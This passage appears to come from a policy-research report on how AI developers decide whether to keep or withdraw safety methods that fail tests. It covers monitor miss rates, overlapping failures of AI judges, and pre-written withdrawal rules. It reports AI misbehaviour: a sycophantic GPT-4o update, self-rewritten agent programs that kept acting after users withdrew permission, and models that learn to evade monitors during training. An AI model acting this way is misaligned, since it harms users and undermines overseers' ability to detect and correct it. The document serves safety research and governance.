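| GPT-4o update, at launch | Continued | None | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
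| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Continued | Yes | Yes | No | Not known | Yes | No |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Continued | None | Not known | Yes | Not known | No | No |

None of the four withdrawals cost the developer much existing revenue. In these cases, a low cost looks more like a condition for withdrawal than a cause of it. OpenAI could also have cancelled the GPT-4o update before launch at little cost, and xAI could have held back Grok Code Fast 1, but both companies went ahead.

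The best single comparison supports public alarm as a predictor of withdrawal. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite warnings from staff, then withdrew it after users complained, although the update, its fault and the earlier version available as a fallback were the same before and after launch. Better evidence may also explain some of the difference, since three days of real use showed how the model behaved with millions of people. Four months later, OpenAI restored GPT-4o when many users wanted it back, despite the earlier outcry.

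Substitutes, published pass marks and objections do not distinguish the four withdrawals from the three cases of continued use. Developers had a substitute in two of the withdrawals and in at least two of the cases of continued use. Only one of the seven cases had a published pass mark, and in that case xAI released its model even though the model had failed to meet it. The table leaves out investors and the power to block a release because too little is known about either in most cases.

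Eleven decisions are too few for statistics, and seven of them are OpenAI's. The way cases become public also distorts the comparison. A company can present a cancelled launch as proof that it takes safety seriously, but gains nothing by announcing that it ignored a bad result. Google, for example, disclosed its models' break-ins only after a newspaper asked. Suppose developers withdrew something after 10 of 50 bad results and carried on after the other 40. If they announced eight of the withdrawals and journalists discovered four of the other cases, withdrawals would make up two-thirds of the 12 public cases but only 20% of all 50.

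Some omissions have the opposite effect, because companies presumably also drop many faulty early versions without telling anyone. The column for public alarm is the least reliable, because an outcry is often why a case becomes known.

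## How to decide whether to keep using a method that failed

A safety method that fails a test may still be worth keeping. If a filter was supposed to block 90% of harmful requests but blocks only 60%, the claim about it was wrong, but the filter still stops more than half of those requests. The developer therefore has to decide separately what to claim about the filter and whether to keep using it.

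### What to ask, and in what order

The developer should first ask what the method still achieves alongside its other safeguards. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, shows how misleading a method's score can be when the method is tested alone. Yang tested safeguards that check each action an AI agent proposes before it runs. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the action's text, and the others were four AI models acting as judges. Each had to pick out the 560 actions that should be blocked from a set of 1,119.

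A method's miss rate alone doesn't show whether it makes the whole system safer. Adding rules about cloud computing cut the share of harmful actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the system as a whole caught no more of them, because any three of the AI judges together already caught the extra cases. A crude list of 50 banned patterns missed 85.7% of the harmful actions but caught two or three that each trio of judges had missed. These figures count an action as missed if the safeguard only referred it to a human.

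The developer should then list the decisions that relied on the refuted claim. Suppose the developer lets agents work overnight without human approval because a monitor was supposed to catch 90% of their harmful actions. If the monitor catches only 60%, the developer can keep using it, but no longer has that reason to let the agents work without approval. This step is easy to skip because the people who approved the overnight work may never see the monitor's test results.

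Comparing alternatives is useful only after that, and the best one may not have the best score. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that a technique is especially valuable if it fails in different conditions from the others. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but as often as a single technique if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques on paper and tentatively concluded that they share many of their weaknesses.

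Finally, the developer should work out what would happen if it removed the method. Staff may have stopped checking manually because the method made that seem unnecessary, or another safeguard may depend on the method's output, as when a company bans accounts based on a filter's flags. The developer can find out by switching the method off in a simulation and counting what gets through.

### A worked example

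Suppose a company protects its agents with a filter and a monitor. The filter misses 50% of harmful actions. The company claimed that the monitor would miss only 10%, but in a test it misses 40%. An action does harm only if both safeguards miss it.

A filter that misses 50% of harmful actions might be combined with a monitor that misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 20% of harmful actions get past both (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). If their misses overlap as much as possible, the filter misses everything the monitor misses, so 40% get past both.

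| | Independent misses | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gets past the filter alone | 50% | 50% |
| Gets past both safeguards | 20% | 40% |
| Growth in use that cancels the benefit | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |

Keeping the monitor prevents harm in both cases, as long as the company uses its agents no more than before. Removing it because it failed would raise the share of harmful actions that get through to 50%, from 20% in one case and 40% in the other.

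The company can find out which case it is in by running both safeguards on the same harmful actions. Yang did this and found that how much the misses overlapped varied widely between pairs. The fixed rules missed 13.4% of harmful actions and one AI judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 1.4% of actions, and they both missed 1.3% (7 of 560). Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. Using judges from different companies didn't reliably reduce the overlap. A developer whose filter and monitor are both language models should therefore expect them to miss many of the same actions.

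Yang's results are less certain for the pair that did well, because the data were compatible with independence but did not establish it, and nobody was trying to get past the safeguards. On a set of risky commands from another research team, the rules and the judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The rules also missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in areas they had not been written for, such as cloud systems, so a safeguard can fail independently of the others and still be weak.

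### How trust in a safeguard can cancel its benefit

The calculation changes if the company uses its agents more because it trusts the monitor:

harm = amount of use × share of actions that are harmful × share of those that get past both safeguards

If the share of harmful actions stays the same, the monitor's benefit disappears when use reaches a certain multiple of its old level, equal to the miss rate without the monitor divided by the miss rate with it. That multiple is 50/20 = 2.5 if the misses are independent, and 50/40 = 1.25 if they overlap as much as possible. In the second case, a company that expands use by a third does more harm than it would have at the old level with no monitor.

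The false claim makes such an expansion look safe. The company believed the monitor missed 10% of harmful actions, so it expected only 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% to get past both safeguards, a tenth of what would get past the other safeguard alone. It might then expand use fivefold and expect total harm to halve. At the monitor's actual miss rate, harm would double if the two safeguards' misses are independent and quadruple if they overlap as much as possible.

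Growth in the agents' use counts against the monitor only if trust in the monitor caused it. If customers would have used the agents five times as much anyway, the monitor still prevents harm. The extra use may also be worth the extra harm, but then the company should defend that choice openly instead of citing the monitor.

People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 1975 finding by Peltzman that seatbelt laws were associated with more aggressive driving, which partly offset the protection. This evidence is about drivers, and the offset was only partial, so it doesn't show that AI developers would cancel a safeguard's whole benefit by taking more risks.

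Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that a safety measure can do harm if an AI system is certain to fail eventually, if a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, and if the measure delays the first failure until the system is more powerful. They compare this to a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher and so make the fall worse.

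They consider several replies, including that safety may improve faster than danger grows, that developers can limit the damage from a failure, and that a worse first failure may teach people more. They think all of these replies face serious difficulties. Still, it is a lot to assume that failure is certain, and a decision about one monitor doesn't require that assumption. The company in the example can keep the benefit by refusing to treat the monitor as a reason to expand use.

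### Keep the method, withdraw the claim

In the example, the company should keep the monitor, tell staff and customers that it misses far more than expected, and reverse any expansion that relied on the old figure. It should then decide whether to release the agents as if the monitor caught nothing. If letting through 50% of harmful actions would be unacceptable, the company should not rely on the failed monitor to justify the release.

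The company could later rely on the monitor for a smaller claim, such as that the two safeguards together miss no more than 25%, but it would need to run a new test of both safeguards on the same actions. OpenAI did part of this when it narrowed its claim about chain-of-thought monitoring, but it set no public limit on how much worse the monitoring could get.

### When removal is better

Removal is better when false alarms hurt people more than the method helps them. False alarms add up across safeguards, because an action goes ahead only if no safeguard flags it. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed under 4% of harmful actions but flagged 20% of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5, tested under slightly different conditions, missed 17% and flagged 1%. If a false alarm only interrupts a coding agent, a developer might reasonably prefer Sonnet 4.6, the stricter judge. That preference is harder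 to justify when a false alarm could lead to a student being accused of cheating, as with OpenAI's text detector.

A safety claim can also mislead users who never hear that the company has withdrawn it. Suppose parents let their children use a chatbot because it has a filter for young users, and the filter fails its test. The company can correct its advertising, but many parents won't see the correction. Just removing the filter would make things worse, so the company should close the chatbot to children until it has a filter that works.

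The third case is a method that hides failures. If a developer keeps training a model until its monitor stops raising alarms, the model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the monitor can't detect. Because the developer can no longer learn much from the absence of alarms, the developer should stop using the monitor in training. Sometimes removing one of the monitor's sources of information is enough. In UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor, for example, Astra missed more violations when it could read the monitored model's reasoning.

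### Writing the withdrawal rule before the test

A developer can avoid much of the argument over a failed test by writing down beforehand what would make it stop relying on the method. The company in the example might write this rule for the next version of its monitor:

| Part of the rule | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor misses no more than 10% of harmful actions |
| Number of runs | 300 new harmful actions, planted in realistic tasks |
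| Pass mark | No more than 20 misses |
| Who decides | Outside testers report the result, and an executive who did not approve the monitor applies the rule |
| Default | After a failure, or if there is no result by the deadline, use returns to its earlier level and a person approves every risky action |
| Re-tests | One for each version with a real change, on new actions, with every attempt reported |
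| Disclosure | 30 days after the result, whatever it is |

The pass mark is 20 misses rather than 30 to allow for luck. A monitor with a true miss rate of 10% would have about a 3% chance of passing, while one with a true miss rate of 5% would have about a 90% chance.

The rule also has to define a miss. Some of Yang's judges could refer an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it, and one did so for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. That judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if a referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it doesn't. Changing the definition reversed five of the study's conclusions. A referral should count as a catch only if a person will be available to handle it.

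The default matters most when the result is late or disputed. Bodkin and colleagues address this in detail in their October 2026 proposal for comprehension audits, which test staff on their own work. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline and makes a manager responsible for fixing the gap. After a failure, an executive becomes responsible, and the pause on dependent releases also covers internal ones.

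Three other outcomes cover what happens around the grade:

- **Unable to assess:** the audit meeting did not take place in time. The work stops as if it had failed, until the meeting happens, so a team gains nothing by delaying.
- **Appeal pending:** the team disputes the finding. The restrictions stay in force while a review board decides.
- **Remediation verified:** the examiners have confirmed the repair, and the restrictions end.

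A developer could use the same outcomes for tests of a safety method, with "unable to assess" covering any test it never finished. A rule also needs to state clearly when a developer can resume using something that failed. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a threshold after it added the required safeguards and confirmed in a follow-up assessment that the model didn't need stronger ones.

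Bodkin and colleagues also calculate how many audits a company needs. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90.

### What runs when every version fails

A developer who rejects every proposed repair may still have the faulty version running. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AI agents that improve their own software. Language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that act only with a user's permission. Some rewritten programs saved money by storing an earlier permission instead of checking it again, so they kept acting after the user had withdrawn it.

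In each round, a language model proposed two new versions of a program, and the researchers tested both along with the current version. They compared two rules for what to do if all three failed. One kept the current version, and the other went back to the original program, which was known to be correct. The researchers applied both rules to the same 42 failed programs, using the same proposals and test results.

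All three versions failed in six cases when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the program and in eight when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while using the fallback restored a correct one. In a separate run with a weaker model, an unsafe program stayed in use for nine more rounds, although every candidate failed the full tests in each round.

A rule for keeping a failed program will obviously keep it, but the experiment also shows that sometimes no program passes, even with strong models, and that better testing doesn't resolve this. So someone has to decide in advance what to run when that happens.

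The fallback must also pass the current tests. In another experiment, the researchers changed the permission rules, and some programs that had passed the old tests failed the new ones. They advise using an older version only if it passes the current tests, and pausing otherwise. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 shows why, because Altman also considered the restored version too sycophantic.

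This result transfers only partly to frontier developers. The logic still applies, because rejecting a new model never switches off the old one. But developers can't expect the perfect success rate, which depended on having a correct original program and correct tests. No frontier developer has a model known to be safe, and developers' tests miss things. The researchers also tried their methods, including rollback, on simulated customer service for airlines and shops, and none clearly changed how often the agents succeeded.

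Zhang and colleagues stopped the unauthorised actions by pausing the faulty program, but if a developer pauses a faulty monitor, the agents carry on without it. When a safeguard fails, the default should therefore be to pause or limit the activity it was protecting.

### Objections to fixed rules

One objection to fixed rules, which Karnofsky raises in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that AI changes so fast that a company can end up bound to a rule that no longer helps. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may also satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He worries, for example, that Anthropic's rule about protecting model weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements to its general security.

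A rule in Yang's study did not work as intended. Yang had decided beforehand that if the AI company supplied a different version of a judge from the one requested, the main analysis would use only the more common version. The rule was meant for rare exceptions, but 50 of 112 batches for one judge came from another version, and following the rule would have discarded about half the harmful actions. Yang instead used all the data, reported the results both ways and disclosed breaking the rule.

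A withdrawal rule can specify who may grant an exception and require that person to publish the reason. An exception should be easier to accept when it doesn't favour the person who grants it. Yang kept to another rule, which set the standard for concluding that two safeguards fail independently. When the results did not meet that standard, Yang reported that instead of choosing an easier standard.

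The more serious objection is that burdensome rules discourage honest testing, as Karnofsky said of Anthropic's old policy. Williams and Freund accept this point in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, and conclude that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow.

The objection is weaker against a rule for a single method, where the default might be to return to last month's level of use. Outside testers also have less reason to avoid a bad result than the team that built the method. Applying the default when there is no result removes the advantage of not testing. These measures don't remove the incentive completely, because the company still chooses which claims to test and can set a pass mark it expects to meet.

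Karnofsky's account also includes evidence that rules work. He believes Anthropic made its models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without its policy. The work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the written commitment helped to get it. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. His account is the informed opinion of someone who helped to run the policy, not a measurement.

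A weak rule may backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) mathematically models a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI and firms that adapt it. In the model, weak safety standards can backfire, while stronger standards that apply to both the creator and the adapting firms can make the technology safer and leave all of them better off, because each can count on the others to meet the standard. This result concerns regulation and depends on the model's assumptions. Without a regulator's penalties, a company's own rule isn't believable unless outsiders can at least see when the company breaks it.

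Nobody has yet tried the comprehension audits at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure would not require the company to stop anything. The pilot would show whether the grades are reliable, but not whether the company would act on them when a launch was at stake.
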